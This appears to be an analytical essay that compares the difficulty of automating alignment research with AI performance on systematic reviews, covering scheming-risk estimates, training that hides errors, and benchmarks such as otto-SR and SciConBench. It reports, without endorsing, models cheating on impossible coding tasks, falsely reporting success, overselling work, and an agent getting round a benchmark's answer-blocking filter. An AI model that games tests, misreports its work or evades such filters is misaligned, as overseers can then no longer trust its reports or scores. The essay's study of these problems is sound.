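Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in his 2024 essay *Crisp and fuzzy tasks*. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) builds on this distinction. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. The paper's examples are proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, for example about what a research paper implies.

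Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though exact rules for deciding this are difficult to write down. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which they call hard to supervise. Disagreement alone is a smaller problem, because adding judges helps when their errors are random but not when they all err in the same direction. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of supporting evidence. They gave up this belief only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

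A review contains both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Deciding whether a trial was randomised is usually crisp, while deciding how much it matters that the ferry crew knew who had taken ginger is fuzzy. The fuzzy steps most resemble open-ended research, so they make the better testbed, but reviews offer no settled reference answers for them. When two reviewers rate the same trial differently, a third person can tell that the task is fuzzy, but not whether reviewers as a group are too lenient.

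Physicists eventually corrected their mistake because other people ran new experiments. Bowkis and colleagues accept that such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, but argue that alignment research often cannot rely on it. If researchers wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe, they may find out only after it has done serious harm. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, suggests that a task may be fuzzy partly because there is no safe way to try something and see what happens.

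The argument is strongest where trying out a result is dangerous, slow or very expensive. It applies less to the blurred-photograph classifier, because a company can test the classifier on new photographs, and failure would do little harm.

### Why training and decomposition may not solve the problem

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe. This research feeds into an overall estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. The researchers assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and worry instead about ordinary errors that nobody notices, which checks on systematic reviews are also meant to catch.

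The problem starts when developers train an agent on human approval, because this removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90% of the 80 that are easy to notice and 10% of the other 20, so they catch 74 and miss 26. If training then removes nine tenths of the easily noticed errors and none of the others, 28 remain, of which reviewers catch about 9 and miss about 19.

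The agent has improved in this invented case, since fewer errors get past the reviewers. But the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 74% to 33%. Someone who still relied on the old rate would infer from the 9 errors caught that about 3 had slipped through, when 19 had. Bowkis and colleagues fear that further training could also make the remaining errors harder to spot.

Steel calls an intervention structure-altering if it changes the system in ways that make earlier knowledge of it unreliable. Trott retells Steel's example of an irrigation scheme that let Malaysian villagers grow two rice crops a year. At first the scheme helped poorer villagers, who worked for wages. Then landowners needed faster harvests, so they rented combine harvesters and hired fewer people. Training an agent against a check may alter the agent in a similar way, so the check's catch rate before training may be a poor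 guide to its rate afterwards.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to get reliable work on tasks that people cannot judge well. One is to train the agent on an easier, related task and hope the skill carries over. If the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model behaves honestly, the easier task might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent could become very good at these predictions without learning to notice what the existing tests leave out.

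Developers cannot check whether that has happened by scoring the agent on the real task, because they lack a reliable score for it, which is why they chose a substitute. This is the extrapolator's circle again. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways out. Developers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or they could get better at judging the real task.

Their other option is to split a hard task into parts that people can judge. Ought recommended this for literature reviews. Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts will still need judgement, such as deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether the next agent will scheme. A mistake there may undermine any conclusion that cites the experiment. People must also put the parts back together, which is difficult when the parts share assumptions.

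### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by imagining ten papers by one agent, each providing evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how AI models behave. They give no figures, but invented ones show how much this shared assumption matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next agent is scheming before anyone reads the papers. Each experiment gives a reassuring result 80% of the time if the agent is not scheming, and 40% of the time if it is. Suppose also that all ten results are reassuring.

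If the papers were independent, each would double the odds that the agent is not scheming. Ten doublings give odds of 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming would be about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if so, each experiment gives a reassuring result 80% of the time whether or not the agent is scheming. Without scheming, the probability of ten reassuring results is 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%. With scheming, it is

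0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%.

The odds against scheming are then only about 10 to 1, which makes the probability of scheming about 9%, more than 90 times the earlier figure. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the theory. A checker could review each paper without finding anything wrong with how the experiment was run.

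Review teams deal with a simpler version of this. If the crew had known who took ginger in all three ferry trials, combining the trials would have made the result look more precise without making it less biased. Under GRADE, reviewers can lower their certainty in the whole body of evidence for this reason. Researchers could likewise ask what would make all their results wrong together. But GRADE users have a standard list of problems to look for, while Bowkis and colleagues expect that some of the assumptions AI-written papers share will be unknown.

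Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal the connection either. If someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match as a third result, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. A panel of papers or checkers could be linked in this way even if every pair looked independent.

Reading only a few key papers would simplify the problem, but then the conclusion would depend on whoever chose them, possibly an AI agent.

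A cautious reader can avoid false confidence by giving all the papers less weight from the start. In the example, someone who allowed for a 10% chance of a shared flaw would correctly arrive at 9%. Such a reader would, however, learn little from a large volume of AI research. The danger is greater for a reader who thinks the chance of a shared flaw is 0.1% when it is really 10%.

### Checking the work and checking its source

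The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He distinguishes between output-focused and process-focused evaluation. To decide whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can check its contents, which is output-focused, or ask who wrote it and how, which is process-focused. Most real judgements use both.

Ought used "process" to mean the steps of a piece of work, but in Carlsmith's scheme, breaking a review into steps and checking each one is a way to evaluate the output. For Carlsmith, evaluating the process means learning about the AI itself, for example by studying its behaviour in many situations or looking at its internal workings, to predict how it will behave on tasks where people cannot judge the output well.

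Carlsmith thinks evaluating the output should work for much research, because people have judged research output well in the natural sciences. He describes three kinds of work. In the first, a metric such as a classifier's accuracy measures success. In the second, ordinary empirical science, people have to interpret results but can test their interpretations with more experiments. In the third, which he calls conceptual research and which includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often still disagree. He expects AI research of this third kind to be the hardest to evaluate, and would use automated empirical research to improve the methods for evaluating it.

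By this account, most of the blurred-photograph project is easier to oversee than "open-ended" makes it sound. If the AI scientist attributes its gain to blurred training pictures, a checker can test this by training another classifier on the same number of sharp ones. Unlike in a review, the checker can produce new evidence, and the AI scientist's explanation makes predictions to test.

Carlsmith also sets a lower bar than perfect oversight. He wants to first automate research at the level of top human experts, who already judge one another's work. He notes that the comparison is imperfect, because people have reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do good research and may lack such evidence about an AI. He doubts that splitting up a task always helps. A large team of average online workers probably could not judge a new piece of string theory, however finely the task was divided.

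Leike (2026) is optimistic for partly different reasons. In *Alignment is not solved*, he admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which his team had reference answers do not benefit from reasoning. But he notes that researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment, so automated researchers may not need to be good at every fuzzy task. A system with poor research taste could also try many ideas, keep the best findings and repeat those experiments to check the results.

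Repeating an experiment would expose a lucky result, which is the main risk when an agent tries 20 useless ideas. It would not expose a flaw in the design, since every repetition would share it. Keeping the best findings also requires someone to recognise them. Leike adds that decisions about taste take up only a small part of researchers' time. But those decisions can still be important. The ferry team might have chosen its question in an afternoon, and a poor choice would have wasted all the work that followed.

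Another hopeful view is that AI systems trained on a growing range of checkable tasks will also become good at tasks people cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, citing a 2026 interview. They accept that models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but reply that people can readily tell good writing from bad, so developers could train for it directly. If so, models' success at writing is weak evidence that they will do well on tasks where human feedback misleads.

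The best reply to their doubts about splitting up tasks, and one they accept, is that the parts can require judgement as long as people judge each part more accurately than the whole. In Ought's placebo experiment, for example, checking every paragraph worked better than picking one.

Splitting a conclusion into parts may help only if the parts are much easier to judge than the whole. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten judgements, a mistake in any one of them would make it wrong, and a checker gets each right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the checker gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. A checker who could judge the whole conclusion correctly 70% of the time would do better without splitting it. At 98% accuracy on each part, the figure rises to about 82%, and splitting helps.

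### What evidence could settle

Evidence cannot settle every part of this disagreement. Whatever the experimental results, researchers cannot directly validate a substitute task against a real task that nobody can score, and papers that share a possible flaw provide less evidence than independent ones. Several other premises are claims about how people and AI systems behave, and could turn out to be false.

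- People judge research with a consistent bias, instead of merely disagreeing about it. To test this, researchers could ask experts to judge work on questions whose answers are already known but not public, and see whether the experts' mistakes lean in one direction.
- AI systems make more errors where checks are weak. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), reports that AI systems oversell their work mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, and people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. A stricter test would compare what ordinary checks find with what a much more thorough audit finds in the same work.
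- Skill on checkable tasks does not carry over to tasks that are hard to supervise. If successive models improved at both, as measured by answers that became available later, this premise would look doubtful.
- Splitting a research task leaves parts that are not much easier to judge. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot. Researchers could give non-experts different kinds of help and use the experts' verdicts to see which kind improves their judgement.
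- Papers by AI agents share more mistakes than papers by different human teams. The studies of AI judges found strongly correlated errors on short questions, but whole research projects involve many more choices, and the correlation could be higher or lower.

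## AI accuracy in reviews, from fixed rules to judgement

In a systematic review, screening and data extraction are fairly well-defined tasks, while risk-of-bias assessment and the final conclusion depend more on judgement. Reviews are therefore a natural experiment on how AI copes as tasks become less well defined. If AI depends on fixed rules and agreed answers, its accuracy should fall from one stage to the next.

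People also agree with one another less at the later stages. An AI that matches a human rating half the time may be doing badly or as well as a second human would, so each AI score needs to be reported with the rate at which humans agree with each other.

### Screening and data extraction

The most favourable results come from otto-SR, a system that Cao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, it uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction. Its developers tested it in four phases, and in the first two they compared it with graduate-level researchers doing the same work.

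In the screening phase, otto-SR sorted 32,357 records from five published reviews. The reference answers were the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full papers. otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible studies, and the human researchers found 81.7%. Specificity was nearly equal, at 97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for the researchers, so otto-SR did not find more studies simply by accepting more records. In the extraction phase, which covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and the researchers 79.7%. The developers set the reference answers for this phase by blinded adjudication of the original reviewers' extractions.

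The human screeners missed nearly one in five of the studies that the original teams had included. They may have known the topics less well than those teams, but the result still shows that a human screener's decisions can't be assumed correct.

In the last phase, the developers ran otto-SR on 12 reviews from one issue of Cochrane's database, containing 146,276 records in total. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Because the run updated the reviews as well as reproducing them, some of the 50 extra studies may be newer than the original searches. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Cao's May 2026 conference abstract reports that the work took two days, compared with about 12 work-years for people, and calls the performance "superhuman".

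That description leaves out some human work. Two people checked every discrepancy before the new meta-analyses used otto-SR's output. If the first phase's specificity of 97.9% held here, otto-SR would have accepted about 3,000 ineligible records, or some 27 for every eligible study, and someone would have had to remove them. The people who ran the tests also built the system, and as of 2026 they had not released it to the public, so outside reviewers cannot easily repeat the work.

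A larger evaluation had more mixed results. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports a blinded two-year programme that compared AI systems with human-produced datasets for completed reviews. It covered 20,594 titles and abstracts, 2,066 full papers and 51,352 extracted data points.

On titles and abstracts, the AI systems reached what the evaluators call a practical sensitivity of 89–98%, with a specificity of 68–89%. On full papers, they kept at least 99% of the eligible studies but rejected only 6–22% of the ineligible ones. Accepting every paper would score 100% and 0%, so the systems did little screening at this stage. The evaluators had tuned them this way to avoid losing studies. Their overall accuracy was still 75–93%, but only because most papers that got this far were eligible (roughly 70–94%, judging by the other figures).

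For data extraction, the evaluators scored accuracy and completeness separately. Accuracy had a median of 100% and never fell below 98%, while completeness had a median of 92% and fell as low as 85%. The AI's main failing was leaving data out, and it left out more when a study had several subgroups, a lot of data or non-significant findings. Omitting non-significant findings is the most worrying because it makes a treatment look better than it is. Linking every extracted value to its source would not reveal these omissions, since a missing value has no link.

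The same programme had the AI write nine narrative summaries of data tables, a task closer to judgement. Human raters called all but one good or medium, and the summaries had fewer than two errors per study. Nine summaries are too few to show much more. The evaluators concluded that AI was a strong aid to experts but "not yet" an independent agent.

Results also depend on the model. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three older models on five reviews. At the title-and-abstract stage, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each found 90–100% of the eligible studies, while Qwen 2.5 found 77–89%. Each review had only 20 to 70 eligible studies, so a couple of misses could change a score by several points. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* reports that, in a continually updated review, an AI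 kept every study that people finally included and saved about 80% of the screening work. It adds that data extraction remained difficult for complex studies.

Even data extraction requires some judgement. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, two people independently judged whether each value that an AI had extracted was an error. Depending on the model, they agreed on 90–96% of the values for background data about the studies, but on only 76–87% for outcome data. Reviews pool the outcomes, and a trial may report them at several time points, for several groups and in several units. If two people disagree on a fifth of the values, a reported accuracy of 93% on such data depends a good deal on whose verdicts the evaluators used.

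### Risk of bias

Cochrane's current tool for judging randomised trials, RoB 2, also has written rules. It divides the assessment into five domains, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and whether the people measuring the outcome could have been influenced. The rules set the questions in each domain, but reviewers still need judgement to answer them. Reviewers then rate each domain as low risk, some concerns or high risk, and give the trial an overall rating.

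Studies of these ratings usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p* is the share of items on which they agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). It is 1 when they agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, took one trial from each of 100 Cochrane reviews. They used 25 trials to develop instructions for ChatGPT-4o and the other 75 to test it. The model saw only each trial's methods section. Its overall risk-of-bias rating matched the Cochrane reviewers' rating on 50.7% of trials. By chance it would have matched 37.1%, so kappa was (0.507 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371), or about 0.22. Agreement was higher on whether the trial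 had randomised its patients properly, at 78.7% with a kappa of 0.54.

These figures look better when compared with human agreement. Rose and colleagues cite earlier estimates in which two people agreed on anywhere from 16% to 81% of risk-of-bias assessments. They also ran ChatGPT twice on the same trials, and it gave the same overall rating only 74.7% of the time. Rerunning a model is therefore an easy way to find its unstable ratings.

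*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well human raters agree with each other as well as with a model. It compared three sets of RoB 2 ratings for 50 trials from 50 published meta-analyses: those of the original review teams, those of a panel of three people who had not seen the original ratings, and those of ChatGPT-o3. On the overall rating, the kappa with the panel was 0.23 for ChatGPT and 0.36 for the original teams. The panel's members had a kappa of 0.56 among themselves before they reached a consensus. The model agreed with the panel less than the original teams did, but agreement between the human teams was also low. With only 50 trials, the intervals around 0.23 and 0.36 overlap heavily.

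*Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* (Taneri, 2025) found a kappa of 0.51 between ChatGPT-4o and Cochrane authors on 84 trials, within the range of 0.19 to 0.63 it cites for people using RoB 2 in Cochrane reviews. However, 60 of the 84 trials came from a single review of exercise for Parkinson's disease, so the result may reflect that review more than the tool.

The five domains within RoB 2 vary in how much they leave to judgement. The table gives the kappas for each.

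| RoB 2 domain | ChatGPT-o3 and panel (Gandhi and colleagues) | Review authors and panel (Gandhi and colleagues) | ChatGPT-4o and Cochrane authors (Taneri) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Departures from the intended treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
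| Overall rating | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Randomisation ranks first or second in every column, and a reader can usually assess it by checking whether the paper describes a sound method. Departures from the intended treatment, where the reader must decide whether they mattered, scored poorly in all three columns. The other domains follow no clear order. In three of the five domains, ChatGPT-o3 agreed with the panel slightly more than the published reviewers did. These results support the idea that agreement falls as a task leaves more to judgement, but it falls for people as well as for AI.

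ChatGPT was also too lenient in some studies and too severe in others. In Rose and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-4o rated as low risk 12 of the 53 trials that Cochrane reviewers had rated as high risk. In Taneri's sample, ChatGPT rated 19 of 52 trials as high risk where the Cochrane authors had only some concerns. ChatGPT-o3 rated 34% of Gandhi and colleagues' trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original authors. The tools, instructions and models differed between these studies, so a supervisor who learned to correct for leniency in one setting could make ratings less accurate in another.

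Summary figures can mislead here too. The ratings in Taneri show that ChatGPT flagged 21 of the 27 trials that Cochrane authors had rated as high risk, a sensitivity of 78%. Taneri reports the sensitivity as 53%, but that is the share of ChatGPT's 40 high-risk ratings that matched the Cochrane authors' ratings.

All this weakens duplicate independent work, one of the six oversight practices. It saves labour only when the two workers mostly agree, as the ferry screeners did. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, ChatGPT and the panel gave different overall ratings to 54% of trials, so a person resolving every disagreement would have to assess more than half of the trials. Pairing the panel with the original review authors would hardly help, because they disagreed on 46%.

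otto-SR's own results at this stage are far better than any of these. On 345 studies from 12 reviews, Cao and colleagues report agreement of 0.98 on RoB 2, 0.95 on the Newcastle-Ottawa scale for observational studies and 0.74 on QUADAS-2, a tool for studies of diagnostic tests. The measure is Gwet's AC2, which tends to come out higher than kappa when most items fall into one category. That explains only part of the gap. Gandhi and colleagues also calculated AC2, and it was 0.33 between ChatGPT-o3 and their panel on the overall rating and 0.71 within the panel.

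Better instructions or models may account for some of the remaining difference, and the reference answers probably matter too. Cao and colleagues created them through an adjudication that started from the original reviewers' ratings. This process may have settled many points that independent raters would have disputed. They compared otto-SR with human researchers in the first two phases but not in this one, so there is no human figure to compare with the 0.98.

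Simpler rules seem to help both people and AI models. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer and simpler tool called ROBUST-RCT. Three medical students who used it agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.49 before they discussed their ratings, compared with 0.16 in one earlier study of RoB 2. Four AI models agreed with the students' consensus at AC2 values from 0.46 to 0.69. The study covered only nine trials, so its figures are rough. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* tested two models on four appraisal tools and found that they agreed most closely with people on the tools with well-defined decision anchors, meaning explicit descriptions of what earns each rating.

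Better checklists may not be enough to make the checking of AI scientists reliable. Vidor and colleagues caution that higher agreement does not necessarily mean better detection of bias. A tool that checked only whether a trial report contains the word "randomised" would produce almost perfect agreement and miss most of what makes a trial untrustworthy.

### Given the studies and asked for the conclusion

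After judging each trial, reviewers decide what the trials show together and how certain that conclusion is. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested this step by itself. It turned findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions, each comparing an outcome under two treatments. One question asks whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than medicines do. The model received the studies that the Cochrane review had used and chose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

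Of 24 models, all now old, DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the Cochrane answer on 62.4% of the questions. GPT-4.1 matched it on 60.4%, and random guessing would match it on 20%. Reasoning models did no better overall than ordinary ones, and extra training on medical texts usually made a model worse.

Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They tended to commit to a definite, plausible-looking answer. Their accuracy also rose steadily with the certainty rating the Cochrane authors had given the evidence. Polzak and colleagues then told the models to summarise each study's design and population and to grade its evidence, but the pattern persisted. This is only indirect evidence about certainty ratings, because the models did not have to produce GRADE ratings that could be scored, but it suggests that they gave weak studies too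 much credit.

Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies behind a question agreed with the Cochrane answer, and 41% of the time when none did. They take this as a sign that models cannot weigh conflicting evidence. That inference is weakened by their use of DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether each study agreed. If a question has only one study, the model's judgement of that study is nearly the same as its answer to the question. Their finding that accuracy rises with the Cochrane authors' certainty ratings does not have this flaw.

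The test is also harder, or at least less fair, than the phrase "the same studies" implies. Only 114 of the 329 source articles were available in full. For the others, the models saw just the abstract, whereas Cochrane authors would normally work from the full papers. The five possible answers can also overlap. Someone converting the ferry review's low-certainty finding on ginger into a test item could defend "lower", "uncertain effect" or even "no difference" as the correct answer, and a model that chose one of the other two would score zero.

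### Given only the question and the open web

A person who asks an AI system a medical question usually supplies neither the rules nor the studies. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark that tests AI agents in that situation. Its questions come from the stated objectives of more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews, and its reference answers are the reviews' conclusions. An agent gets a question, searches the web and writes a paragraph.

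The Cochrane review is itself on the web, so an agent that finds it can copy the conclusion. Jung and colleagues therefore built a "clean room", a set of search and browsing tools that hides the answer. It removes results from Cochrane's own sites, results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their titles, and anything published after the review. It also blocks web pages that contain the word "Cochrane" or the review's title. In a check of 150 tool outputs, the filter had removed every copy of the target reviews, though a few indirect leaks such as news coverage remained. The filter needs upkeep. For example, one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got round it by requesting a review from a scientific database using an identifier it had memorised.

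To score a paragraph, a program splits it into atomic facts, statements that each contain a single piece of information. A language model then labels each fact as supported by the Cochrane review, contradicted by it or neither. Precision is the share of supported facts multiplied by one minus the share of contradicted facts. Recall is the share of the facts in the Cochrane conclusion that the paragraph covers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a system scores well only if both are high.

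Suppose an agent answers the ferry company's question with four facts: three trials compared ginger with placebo, ginger may reduce vomiting, the evidence is strong, and ginger can cause heartburn. The review supports the first two, contradicts the third and does not mention the fourth. Precision is the share of facts the review supports (0.5) times the share it does not contradict (0.75), or 0.375. If the review's conclusion consists of two facts (ginger may reduce vomiting, and the certainty is low), the agent has covered one, so recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.43. Leaving out heartburn would have raised F1 to 0.47, even though ginger may in fact cause it.

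Jung and colleagues ran eight systems on 268 reviews, all published after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best F1 in the clean room, 0.337, but scored 0.508 without the filter. Every system scored lower when the clean room blocked the answers, by 0.020 to 0.172. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent skill at synthesis was retrieval, and they saw agents look up the Cochrane conclusion even when told not to. The filter also removes a few legitimate pages, which may explain some of the loss.

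Web search helped surprisingly little when the models could not look up the answers. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 from memory and 0.300 with this clean-room search, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 and 0.297. One possible reason is that many Cochrane reviews update earlier editions with similar conclusions, which the models may have seen in training.

A low F1 can come from unverified statements as well as wrong ones. In the clean room, the Cochrane review supported 45.0% of o3-deep-research's statements, contradicted 6.3% and did not settle the other 48.7%. About 88% of the statements that the judge could settle were therefore right. Precision was low mostly because the system wrote a lot that the review did not address, and some of that may be true.

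Wordiness cannot explain why the paragraphs covered less than a third of the facts in the Cochrane conclusions. Only 6% of statements contradicted the review, but with about 30 statements per paragraph, 73% of paragraphs contained at least one contradiction.

Consumer products had these problems too, even though they were not blocked from accessing the Cochrane review. Google's AI Overview scored 0.384, and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522. About half of OpenEvidence's answers contradicted the review on at least one point.

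Jung and colleagues also read 20 logs for errors. They found errors in searching or choosing sources in 6 logs and errors in synthesis in 18. Agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, sometimes when they already had the Cochrane review, and they reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. These two errors need different checks. Linking each claim to its source would expose an invented number, because no source contains it, but could miss overstated certainty, because the study is real and the agent has only exaggerated what it shows.

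In another example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" shows that a diet designed to lower blood pressure prevents heart disease, but the Cochrane review rates the evidence on major cardiovascular outcomes as low to very low in certainty. Some listed errors are less clear. Jung and colleagues say that o3-deep-research reversed the effect of surgery for bleeding in the brain. It reported that large trials found no significant benefit, whereas Cochrane found a possible one. But the agent was describing early open surgery, and the Cochrane sentence covers clot-removal surgery in general, so both could be correct.

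Scoring such statements is itself a matter of judgement. When two doctors independently labelled statements for precision, they agreed on 69% of them, with a kappa of 0.52. For recall, they agreed on 83%, with a kappa of 0.66. In one case, they disagreed about whether a paragraph saying that higher doses of therapy improve movement in the later phases after a stroke supports the claim that extra rehabilitation may help people after a stroke. The AI judge agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other. But Jung and colleagues found that their judge tended to read hedged or implicit statements too literally, a bias that would make the scores somewhat too low.

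According to SciConBench's online dashboard, its developers test the latest model from each of seven leading laboratories every month, plus three fixed models for comparison, on a constant set of reviews and on newly published ones. The newest published scores, from September 2026, cover 185 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol leads with a clean-room F1 of 0.411, with a precision of 0.440 and a recall of 0.450. The next best model scored 0.324, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.312 and 0.299 respectively.

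Comparing 0.411 with the earlier 0.337 is risky because the two sets of reviews differ. But one model, Kimi K3, scored 0.308 on 100 of the earlier reviews and 0.323 on the new ones, which suggests that the new set is not much easier and that most of the improvement is real.

### Comparing the three levels of support

The three tests all use Cochrane reviews, but they give the AI progressively less to work with.

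| Test | What the AI receives | What it has to produce | Best result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | Eligibility rules and the records or papers to process | A decision or number for each item | 96.7% sensitivity in screening, 93.1% accuracy in extraction | 81.7% and 79.7% |
| Polzak and colleagues | The question and the review's studies, often as abstracts | One of five answers | 62.4% correct | None |
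| SciConBench | The question and the open web, with the review blocked | A paragraph | F1 of 0.337 at first, 0.411 in September 2026 | None, though the review's own conclusion scores 0.95 |

Scores fall as the support shrinks, which is consistent with structure accounting for much of the accuracy, but the table cannot establish this. The models differ in kind and release date, and the metrics do not share a scale, so an F1 of 0.411 cannot be compared directly with 62.4% of answers correct. The tasks at the bottom of the table also include more steps, and an agent that has to find its own studies can fail for reasons unrelated to judgement. To isolate the effect of structure, researchers would have to give one model the same reviews at all three levels of support and score the final conclusions in the same way.

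There is better evidence for a narrower point, that supplying the right studies does not by itself produce the right conclusion. Polzak and colleagues gave the models the studies, and the best one still missed more than a third of the answers. Jung and colleagues let agents find their own studies, and most of the errors in the logs arose after the search. The models and tests differed, but in both cases the difficulty was in weighing the evidence. An AI scientist with perfect records of its own experiments would still face that difficulty.

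The lack of a human comparison is a more serious gap. Both of the lower tests count the Cochrane authors as right by definition. Jung and colleagues submitted the Cochrane authors' own conclusions for scoring and got an F1 of 0.95, which shows that the scoring program works but not how well a competent second team would do. They explain that a true baseline would be very hard to obtain because a Cochrane review can take more than two years. A second team would presumably phrase its findings differently, include other details and disagree on some certainty ratings. The AI's score of 0.411 would be close to expert level if such a team scored 0.5, but far below it if the team scored 0.9.

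The Cochrane review may also be wrong or out of date. When Cao and colleagues reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, three of the main results changed their statistical significance. Twelve reviews are too few to show reliably how often this happens, and new studies may account for some of the changes. Still, these benchmarks may count some correct answers as errors and accept some answers that repeat a reviewer's mistake. To find these cases, people would have to redo the review without seeing the AI's answer or the published one.

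## Experiments on people checking AI work

Nobody can redo every review to find out whether an AI got it right, so a person checks the AI's output, usually against the papers it came from. How much this check helps depends on how good the output was, how reliably people notice its mistakes, and whether they have anything to compare it with.

### Data extraction with a human check

Research cited in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) suggests that when people extract data without AI, about 15% of the extracted items contain errors, most of them minor. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites a check of 201 reviews of harmful side effects, which found at least one extraction error in 85% of them.

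Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared data extraction by Anthropic's model Claude, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. They ran the comparison within six ongoing reviews, covering 9,341 data items from 63 studies, and blinded adjudicators judged the results.

| Measure | Claude with a human check | People only |
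|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of the required data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Claude with a human check also took a median of 41 minutes less per study. The two-point gain in accuracy is probably real, since the confidence intervals do not overlap. The difference in major errors could easily be due to chance, as it amounts to fewer than 20 items out of 9,341. The most common error in both groups was a missing item.

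The two methods gave matching results for 77.2% of items and different results for 22.8%. Their error rates of 9.0% and 11.0% add up to only 20%, so errors can't account for all the differences. The adjudicators must have accepted two different answers for roughly 3% of items or more. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether two extractions matched required subjective judgement.

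The experiment cannot show how much the human check contributed, because no group used Claude's extractions unchecked. It also used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

Other studies also found time savings of different sizes. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, extraction with human review took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by people alone. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, ran a randomised trial in which five experienced reviewers worked on papers about mpox, some with AI-written summaries and some without. The reviewers were 7.9 minutes faster with the summaries, but the confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. Accuracy was 100% in both conditions, so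 the trial gives little evidence about whether the reviewers would have caught a bad summary.

### The CESAR study

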